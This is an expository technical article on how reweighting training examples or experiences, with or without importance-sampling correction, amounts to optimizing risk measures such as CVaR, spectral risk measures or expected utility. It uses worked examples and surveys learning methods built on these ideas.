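# When reweighting training experience amounts to optimizing a risk-averse objective

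## Risk measures, sampling weights and a test gamble

Reweighting means making some experiences count more than others during training, either by drawing certain stored examples more often or by scaling up the updates they cause. Designers usually do this for efficiency, because a rare breakdown may occur too seldom for the system to learn much from it. But when the extra weight falls on bad outcomes, the system's payoff estimates drop, and it may start to reject gambles it would otherwise accept. It then behaves as if it were risk-averse, preferring a safe option to a gamble with an equal or higher average payoff.

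Finance and decision theory have risk measures that define risk-averse objectives exactly. Under some weighting rules, a learner trained on reweighted experience maximizes one of these measures exactly. Under other rules it maximizes something else, and some rules don't change what it learns.

### A gamble and a learner

The test gamble is a choice between two options. Safe pays 2 for certain, and Risky pays 4 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05.

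The expected value, or mean, of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Risky has a mean of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−10) = 3.3. A risk-neutral chooser considers only the mean and takes Risky, while a risk-averse chooser may give up the extra 1.3 to avoid the chance of −10. Expected utility theory, the standard account of such choices in economics, explains risk aversion by how much the chooser values each payoff. Other accounts explain it by how much weight each outcome receives.

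*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planning program that must choose between a certain 5 and a coin flip for 10 or 0. If the program stores only an average for each option, it cannot distinguish them, because both average 5.

A learner does not know the probabilities. It observes payoffs one at a time and keeps a running estimate v, which it corrects after each payoff x:

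v ← v + η(x − v)

The gap x − v is the prediction error, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The textbook chapter *model-free methods* derives this rule from the ordinary average. When η is 1/m at the m-th sample, v is exactly the mean of the samples so far. With other shrinking rates, v still converges to the expected value of x if the rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum.

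On Risky, the estimate settles at 3.3, where the positive and negative errors cancel once weighted by probability. A payoff of 4 gives an error of 0.7, and a payoff of −10 gives an error of −13.3. Multiplied by their probabilities, these errors become 0.665 and −0.665, a balance that reweighting disturbs.

### Quantiles, VaR and CVaR

The α-quantile of an option is the lowest payoff x for which the probability of getting x or less is at least α. In finance this is called the value at risk, or VaR. At α = 0.1, Risky has a VaR of 4, because the probability of getting −10 or less is only 0.05 and 4 is the next payoff up. Safe has a VaR of 2, so Risky is better by this measure.

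Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, object that VaR gives only the threshold of the bad cases and does not depend on the size of losses beyond it. If Risky's bad payoff were −1,000 instead of −10, its mean would fall to −46.2, but its VaR at α = 0.1 would still be 4.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Trinh and colleagues write it as an average of quantiles:

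CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of X. With a finite list of payoffs the calculation is short. Sort the payoffs from worst to best, add up probability until it reaches α, count only as much of the last payoff as still fits, and divide by α. The worst tenth of Risky consists of the −10, with probability 0.05, and another 0.05 taken from the 4:

CVaR₀.₁(Risky) = (0.05 × (−10) + 0.05 × 4) / 0.1 = −3

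Safe has a CVaR of 2 at every α. Risky's CVaR is 4 − 0.7/α for α from 0.05 to 1. It equals the mean of 3.3 at α = 1, falls to 2 at α = 0.35, and reaches −10 at α = 0.05, where it stays for all smaller α. At α = 0.1, Risky's CVaR is −3, so a chooser who maximizes CVaR at that level takes Safe.

A common, simpler definition of CVaR fails on this gamble. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) defines CVaR as the mean of all payoffs at or below the VaR, and states that payoffs must vary continuously for this to be correct. Risky's payoffs do not vary continuously, and all of them are at or below its VaR of 4, so the formula returns the plain mean, 3.3, which does not reflect the gamble's risk. Acerbi and Tasche correct the formula by subtracting the surplus probability at the threshold. An abstract for a talk on *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*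 describes the same operation, saying that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR. Here the atom is the 0.95 probability of a 4, of which only 0.05 belongs to the worst tenth.

CVaR can also be estimated reliably from samples. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst fraction α of a sample converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows. A thousand draws of Risky will contain about fifty payoffs of −10, so at α = 0.1 the worst hundred draws are roughly fifty −10s and fifty 4s, with an average near −3. The sample quantile used to estimate VaR may not converge. At α = 0.05, Risky's sample quantile keeps jumping between −10 and 4 however many draws the learner collects, while the average of the worst twentieth converges to −10.

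Names and signs vary across the literature. "Expected shortfall" is CVaR with the sign reversed, so Risky's expected shortfall is +3 at α = 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which made CVaR a practical target for investment portfolios, lists "mean excess loss" and "tail VaR" as further synonyms. Machine-learning papers often measure losses, so high numbers are bad and the worst outcomes are in the upper tail.

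### What reweighting does to an average

Suppose now that each −10 counts k times while each 4 counts once. The learner may draw the −10 k times as often, relative to the 4, or multiply the updates it causes by k. Either way the pushes on the estimate balance at a new point:

v = (3.8 − 0.5k) / (0.95 + 0.05k)

The denominator is the total weight, and dividing by it makes the weights sum to one, so the result is an average. Setting v = 2 gives k = 1.9/0.6, or about 3.17. When k rises above this value, a learner that picks the option with the higher estimate switches from Risky to Safe.

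| k | Share of total weight on −10 | Estimated value of Risky | α at which CVaR gives the same value | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.30 | 1 | Risky |
| 2 | 9.5% | 2.67 | 0.525 | Risky |
| 3.17 | 14.3% | 2.00 | 0.35 | tie |
| 5 | 20.8% | 1.08 | 0.24 | Safe |
| 10 | 34.5% | −0.83 | 0.145 | Safe |
| 19 | 50% | −3.00 | 0.1 | Safe |

At k = 19 the estimate equals CVaR at α = 0.1. The two agree because CVaR is the lowest mean you can get by changing the outcomes' probabilities when none may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.1 the limit is tenfold, so the probability of −10 can rise from 0.05 to at most 0.5, and an equal mixture of −10 and 4 averages −3. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) uses this property of CVaR to build a training method.

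A learner that overweights bad outcomes is not necessarily maximizing CVaR. For any single gamble with two payoffs, every k above 1 gives the same value as CVaR at some α, but if k and α are then held fixed, the two can disagree on other gambles. If the −10 has probability 0.01 instead of 0.05 and k stays at 19, the learner's estimate for Risky is (3.96 − 1.9)/1.18, or about 1.75, so it still prefers Safe. CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, which favors Risky. Counting the bad payoff 19 times and averaging the worst tenth of outcomes are therefore different objectives, though they coincide on the original gamble. CVaR belongs to a wider family, the distortion risk measures, whose weights depend only on an outcome's rank from worst to best. A fixed multiplier on a particular payoff does not follow that pattern.

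### Oversampling with and without correction

Many systems oversample rare or bad events but remain risk-neutral because they use importance sampling, which undoes the oversampling in the update. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the technique by estimating the average height of a crowd at a basketball event where 5% of the people are professional players. An investigator has the heights of 200 players and 100 other people. Pooling all 300 would give the players two thirds of the weight. Averaging each group separately and weighting the two averages by 5% and 95% gives a sound estimate. The tutorial traces the method to Kahn's 1949 work on neutron transport.

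The general argument takes one line. If outcomes occur with probability p(x) and the learner samples them with probability q(x), then multiplying each sampled quantity f(x) by p(x)/q(x) restores the original mean:

E_p[f(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) f(x)]

*Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015) states the one condition for the importance-sampling correction, that the sampling distribution q must be positive wherever the original distribution p is. Kutsuna (2025), in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, proves for neural networks that, with this correction, any positive sampling weights give the same expected direction of training.

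Suppose a learner draws Risky's −10 half the time, ten times its natural frequency. Importance correction then multiplies the resulting update by 0.1. The 4 is drawn the other half of the time instead of 95%, so its update is multiplied by 1.9. With these two factors, the estimate still settles at 3.3 and the learner still chooses Risky. Without them, the same samples drive the estimate to −3 and the learner chooses Safe, so the objective depends on whether the correction is applied.

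The corrected learner's updates are less noisy. At an estimate of 3.3, ordinary sampling produces many errors of 0.7 and a few of −13.3, and the variance of the update, ignoring the learning rate, is 9.31. With half-and-half sampling and correction, the updates are 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33 and 0.1 × (−13.3) = −1.33, with a variance of about 1.77. No other sampling rate gives a lower variance at that estimate. Kutsuna restates the general result that noise is lowest when the learner samples each example in proportion to the size of its gradient, the adjustment it would cause. On this gamble, that means sampling the −10 and the 4 equally often.

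The gain depends on what the correction factors multiply. If the learner applies the factors to the payoff alone and subtracts v afterwards, half-and-half sampling raises the variance to 18.49. The best sampling rate for that version draws the −10 only about 12% of the time and lowers the variance to 7.6. Oversampling at a guessed rate can therefore make learning noisier, even though the mean stays correct.

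*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) presents an algorithm that finds a good rate for simulating rare events as it learns. It was tested on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and a failure in a network with no spare routes led to heavy penalties. The algorithm raised the failure rate in the simulator until each link failed about every 54 days, and it corrected every update for the change. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. A standard learner's estimate, made at the natural failure rate, fluctuated widely and took far longer to settle, but on longer runs it reached the same value. Experiencing failures about 27 times as often as they naturally occur therefore did not make the algorithm's estimate more risk-averse. *FIRE* (2022) applies the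 same kind of correction to server failures in edge computing, in an algorithm that also learns which actions to take.

Curi and colleagues deliberately leave out the correction for oversampling. Their method trains a model on a data set while a sampler learns to pick the examples with the highest losses, within the 1/α limit. The model takes an ordinary training step on whatever the sampler picks. Without the correction, the model ends up minimizing the average loss on its worst examples, which is the CVaR of the loss. They chose this method because the usual way to optimize CVaR draws examples evenly and discards those outside the tail. At α = 0.1, about nine draws in ten then contribute nothing, and the remaining one is weighted tenfold.

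A learner can correct for its sampling and still be risk-averse. Tamar and colleagues also sample bad outcomes more often and correct for it, but they estimate the gradient of CVaR, and the correction preserves that target just as it would preserve a mean. The sampling rate alone therefore doesn't determine what a learner is optimizing, which depends on the weight each outcome carries after all corrections.

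### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the work on reweighting concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) sets out the standard terms. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of later rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks distant ones. A value estimate is the learner's current guess at the expected return from a state, or from an action in that state. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game.

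The learner need not wait for the end of an episode to update its estimates. In Q-learning, a common method, it compares its estimate Q(s, a) for action a in state s with a target made of the reward r just received and its own estimate for the next state s′:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The difference δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the learner moves Q(s, a) a fraction η of the way toward the target. The test gamble has one state, two actions and one-step episodes, so δ reduces to x − v. In longer problems, the target includes the learner's own estimates, so when reweighting lowers the value of one state, it also lowers the values of the states that lead to it.

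Many systems store past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. A buffer with a thousand plays of Risky holds about fifty with a payoff of −10. Uniform sampling preserves that proportion, so the estimate stays at 3.3. Prioritized replay, a popular alternative, samples transitions with large TD errors more often, whether those errors are positive or negative.

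Uneven sampling may still be harmless. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action and draws every Risky transition twice as often, its estimate for Risky still settles at 3.3. If it doubles only the draws of −10 and makes no correction, the estimate falls to 2.67. The effect of a weighting rule thus depends on which outcomes it favors over which others, and on how much of that preference remains after correction. Which weighting rules correspond to which objective, and is that objective worth pursuing?

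## Weighting outcomes by rank: the exact match with CVaR

A learner maximizes CVaR exactly when the weight on each outcome depends only on its rank and follows CVaR's specific pattern. Other patterns of rank weights give other distortion risk measures. The rank u of a payoff x is F(x), the probability that the option yields x or less, so ranks lie between 0 and 1 and increase from the worst outcome to the best. The weight at each rank is set in advance and doesn't depend on the payoff there.

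### From ranks to a risk measure

Let w(u) be the weight on rank u. It is never negative, and it averages 1 over all ranks. The corresponding distortion risk measure is the weighted average of the quantiles:

ρ_w(X) = ∫₀¹ w(u) F⁻¹(u) du

If w(u) = 1 at every rank u, the rank-weighted average of outcomes is the mean. If w(u) is 1/α for ranks up to α and zero above, the average is CVaR at level α.

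The word "distortion" comes from another calculation, which replaces each cumulative probability F(x) with h(F(x)), where h(u) is the total weight on all ranks up to u, and then takes the ordinary mean of the resulting distribution. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) notes that this gives the same result as weighting outcomes by rank. For CVaR at α = 0.1, h multiplies each cumulative probability by ten and caps the result at 1.

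A learner does not see quantiles, only payoffs that arrive one at a time. But when payoffs vary continuously, the rank F(X) of a random payoff is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the quantile at that rank is the payoff itself. Substituting F(X) for u turns the integral into an ordinary expectation:

ρ_w(X) = E[w(F(X)) · X]

The right-hand side is what a reweighted learner estimates. If each update is multiplied by the weight of the payoff's rank, the rule becomes v ← v + η w(F(x))(x − v). The estimate v settles where the weighted errors average to zero, which is at ρ_w(X) because the weights average 1.

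The formula needs a correction for Risky because its payoffs are discrete. The −10 occupies the ranks from 0 to 0.05 and the 4 occupies the rest, but F(x) gives only the highest rank in each block. At α = 0.1, the −10 would get a weight of 10 and the 4 a weight of zero, and the estimate would fall to −10. The correct weight for a tied payoff is the average of w over its block, which is still 10 for the −10 but 0.05 × 10/0.95, or about 0.526, for the 4. The estimate is then −3, the true CVaR. The −10 now has 19 times the weight of the 4, the same multiplier that produced −3 when each −10 counted k times.

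### Which rank weights are risk-averse

Suppose we move a small amount ε from the outcomes at a low rank to an equally likely set of outcomes at a higher rank, without changing the order. The mean stays the same, but the gamble is more spread out. Its value changes in proportion to ε times the difference between the higher rank's weight and the lower rank's. A risk-averse chooser never gains from such a transfer, so the weight w must never increase from the worst rank to the best.

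Measures that meet this condition are called spectral risk measures, a term due to Acerbi. *On Quantile Risk Measures and Their Domain* (2017) shows that CVaR is one and VaR is not. VaR puts all its weight on a single rank and none on the worse ones.

A training rule can fail in the same way. If an engineer discards the worst 1% of outcomes as glitches and trains on the next 4%, the weight jumps from 0 to 25 at rank 0.01, and the learner is not penalized for any deterioration in the worst 1%, however large. Prospect theory, a psychological model of how people choose under risk, breaks the condition among the best outcomes. Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* that it gives extra weight to both tails. A learner with such weights would be averse to rare disasters but also drawn to rare jackpots.

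### Counting the worst outcomes k times

Engineers who oversample bad outcomes seldom discard the rest. A more typical rule counts the worst fraction α of outcomes k times and everything else once. The total weight is then kα + (1 − α), which equals 1 + (k − 1)α. Dividing by it gives a rank weight with two levels, which splits into two parts: a constant that covers every rank, and an extra amount that covers only the worst α. The constant part contributes the mean and the extra part contributes CVaR:

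value = λ · mean + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α, with λ = 1/(1 + (k − 1)α)

With α = 0.05 and k = 10, the total weight is 1.45 and λ is 1/1.45, so the learner maximizes a blend of about 69% mean and 31% CVaR. For Risky, this blend is 0.69 × 3.3 + 0.31 × (−10), or about −0.83. *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same kind of combination and notes that it is a spectral risk measure, up to a positive factor.

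| k | Share of CVaR at α = 0.1 | at α = 0.05 | at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | 8% |
| 100 | 91% | 83% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

A tenfold multiplier therefore has a modest effect when the tail is thin. The mean and CVaR have equal weight in the objective when the multiplier k is 1 + 1/α, which is 21 for the worst 5% of outcomes and 101 for the worst 1%. The learner optimizes CVaR alone only in the limit where all other outcomes have zero weight.

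The formula applies only when the extra weight is assigned by rank. A rule that counts every −10 ten times because of its label has a different objective, as the gamble with a rarer −10 showed.

### Every risk-averse rank weight is a mixture of CVaRs

The split into mean and CVaR works for any weight that never increases. Suppose w drops by an amount d at rank a. The drop means that every rank below a has d more weight than the ranks just above it. CVaR at level a has a weight of 1/a on exactly those ranks, so the drop contributes d × a units of CVaR_a. Whatever weight remains at the best outcome covers all ranks equally and contributes that many units of the mean. When w declines smoothly, the drops become an integral:

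ρ_w(X) = w(1) · E[X] + ∫₀¹ a · (−w′(a)) · CVaR_a(X) da

The coefficients add up to 1 because w averages 1, and none is negative because w never increases. If w increased at some rank, the coefficient there would be negative. For example, the engineer who trains on ranks 0.01 to 0.05 is maximizing 1.25 × CVaR at 0.05 minus 0.25 × CVaR at 0.01. *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (2012) gives the conversions from weights to mixtures and back.

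Suppose a learner draws two payoffs at a time and learns only from the worse one. An outcome at rank u is the worse of the two when the other draw ranks above it, which has probability 1 − u, so its weight is w(u) = 2(1 − u). This learner has an exact risk-averse objective, the average of CVaR over all levels a with density 2a, even though it has no parameter α and never computes a quantile. For Risky, both draws are 4 with probability 0.9025, so the estimate is 0.9025 × 4 + 0.0975 × (−10), or about 2.64. Integrating 2a × CVaR_a gives the same number.

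Kusuoka's theorem extends the result beyond fixed weights to coherent risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs. In the form given in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024), every such measure is the worst case over a set of CVaR mixtures, and for a spectral measure the set has only one member. The version in *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) assumes bounded payoffs and a probability space where any event with positive probability can be split into less likely events that also have positive probability.

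### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR also has a form in which no ranks appear, the worst-case mean that explained the match at k = 19. With an adversary who changes the probabilities p_i to new values q_i, it reads:

CVaR_α(X) = min Σ q_i x_i, where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and Σ q_i = 1

Starting from any permitted q, the adversary can lower the mean by moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one that is still below its limit. It can continue until the worst outcomes are all at their limits and hold all the probability. These outcomes make up exactly the worst fraction α. The same argument covers any weight w that never increases, because an adversary who must assign a fixed list of weights gets the lowest average by giving the largest weights to the worst outcomes.

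Because of this dual form, CVaR can also be read as protection against shifts that multiply the weight of parts of the data by up to 1/α, as Curi and colleagues describe. At α = 0.1, for example, a model's average loss on any group that makes up at least a tenth of the training data cannot exceed the CVaR of its loss, even if nobody has identified the group.

Computing CVaR from its definition requires the threshold of the tail, which moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula treats the threshold as one more variable, t:

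CVaR_α(X) = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[max(0, t − X)] }

Raising t slightly adds that increase to the expression in braces but subtracts the same increase multiplied by 1/α times the probability of a payoff below t. The two changes balance when that probability is α, so the best t is the VaR. On Risky at α = 0.1, the expression equals 0.5t − 5 for t between −10 and 4, and 33 − 9t above 4. Its maximum is −3, at t = 4. The tie at 4 needs no special treatment here. At α = 0.05, the expression is −10 for every t from −10 to 4, so the best threshold is not unique, although CVaR is.

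For a loss L, where high values are bad, the formula becomes the minimum over t of t + (1/α) E[max(0, L − t)]. The expression being minimized is an ordinary average, so standard training methods can minimize it over the model and t together. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) extends the formula to every spectral risk measure by using a separate threshold for each CVaR in the mixture.

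### Why the weights can stay constant in the gradient

Now let the outcomes be the losses L_i(θ) of a model with parameters θ on its training examples. The largest losses are the worst outcomes, so the adversary chooses q to make the weighted loss as high as possible. To train on CVaR, one needs its gradient, the direction in which it changes with θ. A change in θ alters the losses, but it can also alter their ranks and therefore the weights. The product rule gives a term for each effect:

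Σ q_i ∇L_i + Σ L_i ∇q_i

The second term is zero. The adversary's q already maximizes the weighted loss at the current θ, so a small change in q has no first-order effect. This is the envelope theorem, which lets us differentiate a maximum while holding the maximizing choice fixed. The same result follows more directly from the ranks. The weights change only when two examples swap ranks, and their losses are equal at that moment, so exchanging their weights leaves the total unchanged.

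Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025) write out the equivalent step for the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*. The gradient includes a term for the change in the threshold t, multiplied by the derivative of the objective with respect to t. That derivative is zero at the best t, so this term vanishes.

The trainer can therefore compute the losses, sort them, assign weights by rank, and take an ordinary gradient step that treats the weights as constants. This argument requires losses that vary smoothly with θ on fixed examples, but a policy's parameters change which payoffs occur, so training a policy requires a different gradient.

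### Current ranks, ties and small batches

The weights can be held constant within a gradient step, but they must be recomputed from the new ranking at each step. Otherwise the objective is a fixed weighted average of the losses, which has no particular connection to CVaR. For example, if a model has a single parameter θ and two training examples with losses θ² and (1 − θ)², CVaR at α = 0.5 is the larger of the two losses. If training starts at θ = 0.2, the losses are 0.04 and 0.64, and all the weight goes to the second example. Keeping those weights drives θ to 1, where the first example has a loss of 1, so CVaR rises from 0.64 to 1. If the examples are ranked again at every step and the steps are small enough, θ instead approaches 0.5, where both losses are 0.25.

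At θ = 0.5 the two examples are tied. Their gradients are 1 and −1, which cancel only if each example gets half the weight. Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Examples beyond the threshold get their full weight, and those exactly at the threshold share the remaining weight. Any such division gives a valid direction (a subgradient), but some divisions make the model oscillate around the solution until the step size shrinks.

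Small batches change the objective. A trainer usually sees n examples at a time and can rank only those. With batches of ten plays of Risky and α = 0.1, the trainer keeps the worst play in each batch. Only about 40% of batches contain a −10, so the kept payoffs average about −1.62, well above the true CVaR of −3. Keeping the worst two of twenty gives about −2.34, and keeping the worst ten of a hundred comes within 0.03 of −3. Keeping the worst of ten replaces CVaR's step weighting of ranks with the smooth curve 10(1 − u)⁹. Because that curve never increases, the trainer still maximizes a risk-averse distortion measure, but one less cautious than the intended CVaR.

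Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the error is always an understatement of CVaR and that, for losses between 0 and B, it is at most of order B/√(αn). In their experiments with linear classifiers, on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet photos, the error was negligible even with batches of ten. Their methods needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that process the full data set at every step. Risky is a harder case, because its CVaR depends on an event that most batches of ten miss. Levy and colleagues also observe that Kawaguchi and Lu's method, which trains only on the highest losses in each batch, is essentially the same procedure, although Kawaguchi and Lu did not connect it to CVaR.

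Jiang and colleagues avoid the batch error by keeping running estimates of the quantiles during training. For the z-quantile, the estimate rises by γz when a new outcome exceeds it and falls by γ(1 − z) otherwise, where γ is a small step size. The two movements balance when a fraction z of outcomes lies at or below the estimate. The model must change more slowly than the quantile estimates so that they can track it.

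They prove convergence for two versions. In one, the mean squared error of the parameters falls in proportion to k^(−4/7), where k is now the number of steps. The other is simpler and converges faster, at k^(−2/3), but its proof assumes a smooth distortion function, and CVaR's has a kink at α. A hybrid uses the slower version around such irregularities and the faster one elsewhere. In their tests, the methods outperformed existing ones at choosing robust investment portfolios.

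### Learning which examples are in the tail

In the dual form, Curi and colleagues' method, ADA-CVaR, is a game between a learner, which adjusts the model to lower the loss, and an adversarial sampler, which adjusts q to raise it. After each draw, the sampler multiplies the drawn example's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss divided by its probability of being drawn. Dividing by this probability is an importance correction, needed because the sampler observes only the losses of the examples it draws. The correction applies only to the sampler's weight updates, not to the learner's step.

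The limit on q complicates sampling because the best q spreads its probability evenly over some set of αN of the N examples, and there are far too many such sets to keep a weight for each. ADA-CVaR uses a determinantal point process, a type of probability distribution over subsets, so it can store one weight per example instead.

The method's guarantee bounds the sampler's regret, which is how much better the best fixed q, chosen in hindsight, would have done than the sampler. Over T steps this regret is at most of order √(TN log N), so the regret per step shrinks toward zero as T grows. If the learner also does well, the trained model's CVaR exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most order √(N log N / T), with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

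This bound is weak for large data sets. With 50,000 examples, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 54 million single-example steps (ignoring constants), or more than a thousand passes through the data. The bound also assumes that the learner can nearly solve each weighted training problem, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. Levy and colleagues' bound, which holds for convex losses, does not depend on the number of examples.

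In practice ADA-CVaR was much faster than its bound suggests. In the neural-network experiments it took 7 passes through the data to reach 85% training accuracy, compared with 9 for ordinary training on the mean loss and 21 for a smoothed version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The plain version of that formula, which Curi and colleagues call the truncated loss, never passed 70%. They had to lower its learning rate to keep training stable because its tail gradients were too large.

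In the tests with simple classifiers, the truncated method reached a lower CVaR of the training loss than ADA-CVaR but still classified poorly, because it predicted nearly equal probabilities for every class. ADA-CVaR's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it always minimized CVaR better. A model with nearly equal probabilities can have a lower CVaR than an accurate one. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives 95% probability to its chosen class and is right 95% of the time. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its loss is about 0.05 when it is right and 3.0 when it is wrong. A classifier that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.69 every time. The confident classifier has the lower mean loss, 0.20 against 0.69, but at α = 0.01 its CVaR is 3.0, while the 50–50 classifier's is still 0.69.

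ADA-CVaR matched the accuracy of ordinary training on these tasks and had a much lower CVaR. This is a useful compromise, though ADA-CVaR did not always minimize its stated objective. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the truncated method again had the lowest CVaR and near-uniform predictions.

To make class frequencies differ between training and testing, Curi and colleagues removed more training examples from some CIFAR-10 classes than from others and left the test set unchanged. Trained with α = 0.1, ADA-CVaR had higher test accuracy than the alternatives at every degree of imbalance, though its lead over ordinary training was small with one of the two networks. Curi and colleagues suggest that a network large enough to fit every training example has no losses left to reweight, since its mean loss and its CVaR are then both zero.

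### Newer samplers

Pieraccini and Vanzan explain why drawing from the tail makes training less noisy. Suppose every example in the tail has the same gradient g. If a trainer draws from all the data and multiplies tail gradients by 1/α, its average update is g, with a variance of (1/α − 1)g², or 9g² at α = 0.1. Drawing only from the tail gives the same average with no variance, because every update is g.

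Pieraccini and Vanzan's own method draws from a region slightly larger than the tail and corrects for the difference. It is designed for physical simulations, where evaluating a single loss means solving a differential equation. A fast approximate model first rules out random conditions that clearly fall outside the tail, and the full simulation runs only on the rest. Their test problem was to control how heat leaves a plate whose conductivity is uncertain. The method needed 19% to 22% of the standard algorithm's computing time in one version of the problem and 40% to 84% in another, where the extreme losses came from a tiny range of conditions. The correction does not remove the error that comes from estimating the threshold on a finite sample, which they neglect in their experiments.

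A sampler can also concentrate too early on its current estimate of the tail. The ideal q gives zero probability to every example outside the tail. If a sampler adopts these zeros early in training, while the model is still poor, it will never draw those examples again, even if some of them later become the worst. Asness and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that keeps every probability strictly between zero and its upper limit, so the sampler can still occasionally draw examples from outside the tail.

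They compared it with a similar method whose penalty allows zeros, using both to choose a portfolio of 100 assets to minimize the average loss in the worst 1% of scenarios. With 100,000 scenarios, the method that allowed zeros stalled about 0.023 above the best achievable CVaR, while theirs came within 0.00000001. With 10,000 scenarios, both methods came within 0.000002.

How much computation the new method saves depends on how long loss evaluations take relative to gradient evaluations. On a classification task with 20,000 examples and a 2% tail, it needed about a quarter as many loss evaluations as the best competitor to come within 0.00001 of the optimum, but about twice as many gradient evaluations. When it worked from small random batches, it made more progress per step than a standard method, but each step took more computation because more of the sampled examples were in the tail and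 needed gradients. The convergence proofs assume convex losses, so they apply to these portfolio and classification problems but not to training neural networks.

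## Weighting by the size of the loss or payoff

A trainer can also weight each outcome based on its size alone, so a loss of 3 gets the same weight whether it is the worst in the data or one of the mildest. If the weights multiply the gradients of losses, the trainer maximizes an expected utility, but if they multiply payoffs in an average, the estimate for an option can fall when one of its payoffs improves.

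### Weights on gradients

Suppose a trainer multiplies each example's gradient by φ(L_i), where L_i is the example's current loss, and treats that weight as a constant during the step. By the chain rule,

Σ φ(L_i) ∇L_i = ∇ Σ Φ(L_i), where Φ′ = φ

so training descends the sum of Φ(L_i). If the weight is the loss itself, Φ(L) is L²/2. A model with losses of 1 and 1 then scores better than one with losses of 0 and 2, although their mean losses are equal. Whenever φ increases with the loss, Φ curves upward and large losses cost more than in proportion to their size. This is expected utility with utility −Φ(L), and it is risk-averse. Dividing all the weights by their total over the data set doesn't change the direction of the step, only its length.

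When weights rise with the loss, the training steps must be small. If the trainer weights each example by its loss in the earlier model, where the losses are θ² and (1 − θ)², small steps lead to θ = 0.5, which minimizes θ⁴ + (1 − θ)⁴. If the trainer instead refits the model completely after each reweighting, starting from θ = 0.2, θ jumps to 0.94, then to 0.004, then almost to 1.

Complete refits are safe when the weights fall with the loss, because any refit that lowers the weighted loss also lowers the sum of Φ. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) prove this in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* for self-paced learning, a method that trains on easy examples first. It holds because Φ lies below its tangent lines when φ decreases, and the weighted loss is such a tangent, up to a constant. The simplest self-paced rule ignores examples whose loss is above a cutoff λ. Its objective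 is the capped loss min(L, λ), which stops increasing once L reaches λ. Falling weights therefore protect a model from corrupted data but make it risk-seeking about its losses.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduces a method of this form for language models. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the loss L on a token to which it gives probability p is −log p. The method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by p and holds that factor constant in the gradient. The weight p equals e^(−L), so Φ is −e^(−L), or −p, and the method maximizes the average probability of the correct tokens. The factor must be held constant because differentiating through it would make the objective −p log p, and minimizing that lowers p whenever p is below 1/e, or about 0.37.

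Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared the objective −p with the ordinary loss, −log p. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on −p and 22.7% after training on −log p. Training on −log p but ignoring tokens with probabilities below 0.2, which caps the loss at log 5, gave 38.2%. On medical questions −p and −log p performed about equally, and on puzzles unlike anything in the models' earlier training −log p did better. Neglecting hard examples seems to help when they are mostly noise and to hurt when they contain what the model has yet to learn.

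The weights also need to be updated as the model changes. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that if the model reaches the optimum after every reweighting, Dynamic Fine-Tuning eventually gives all probability to the most common token in the data. Suppose one token follows a phrase 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that starts with equal probabilities gives the first token 98% after ten rounds. When the weights are frozen at a reference model's probabilities, the target stays fixed, with each token's probability proportional to its data frequency times its reference probability. If the reference is also 60–40, the model settles at about 69–31.

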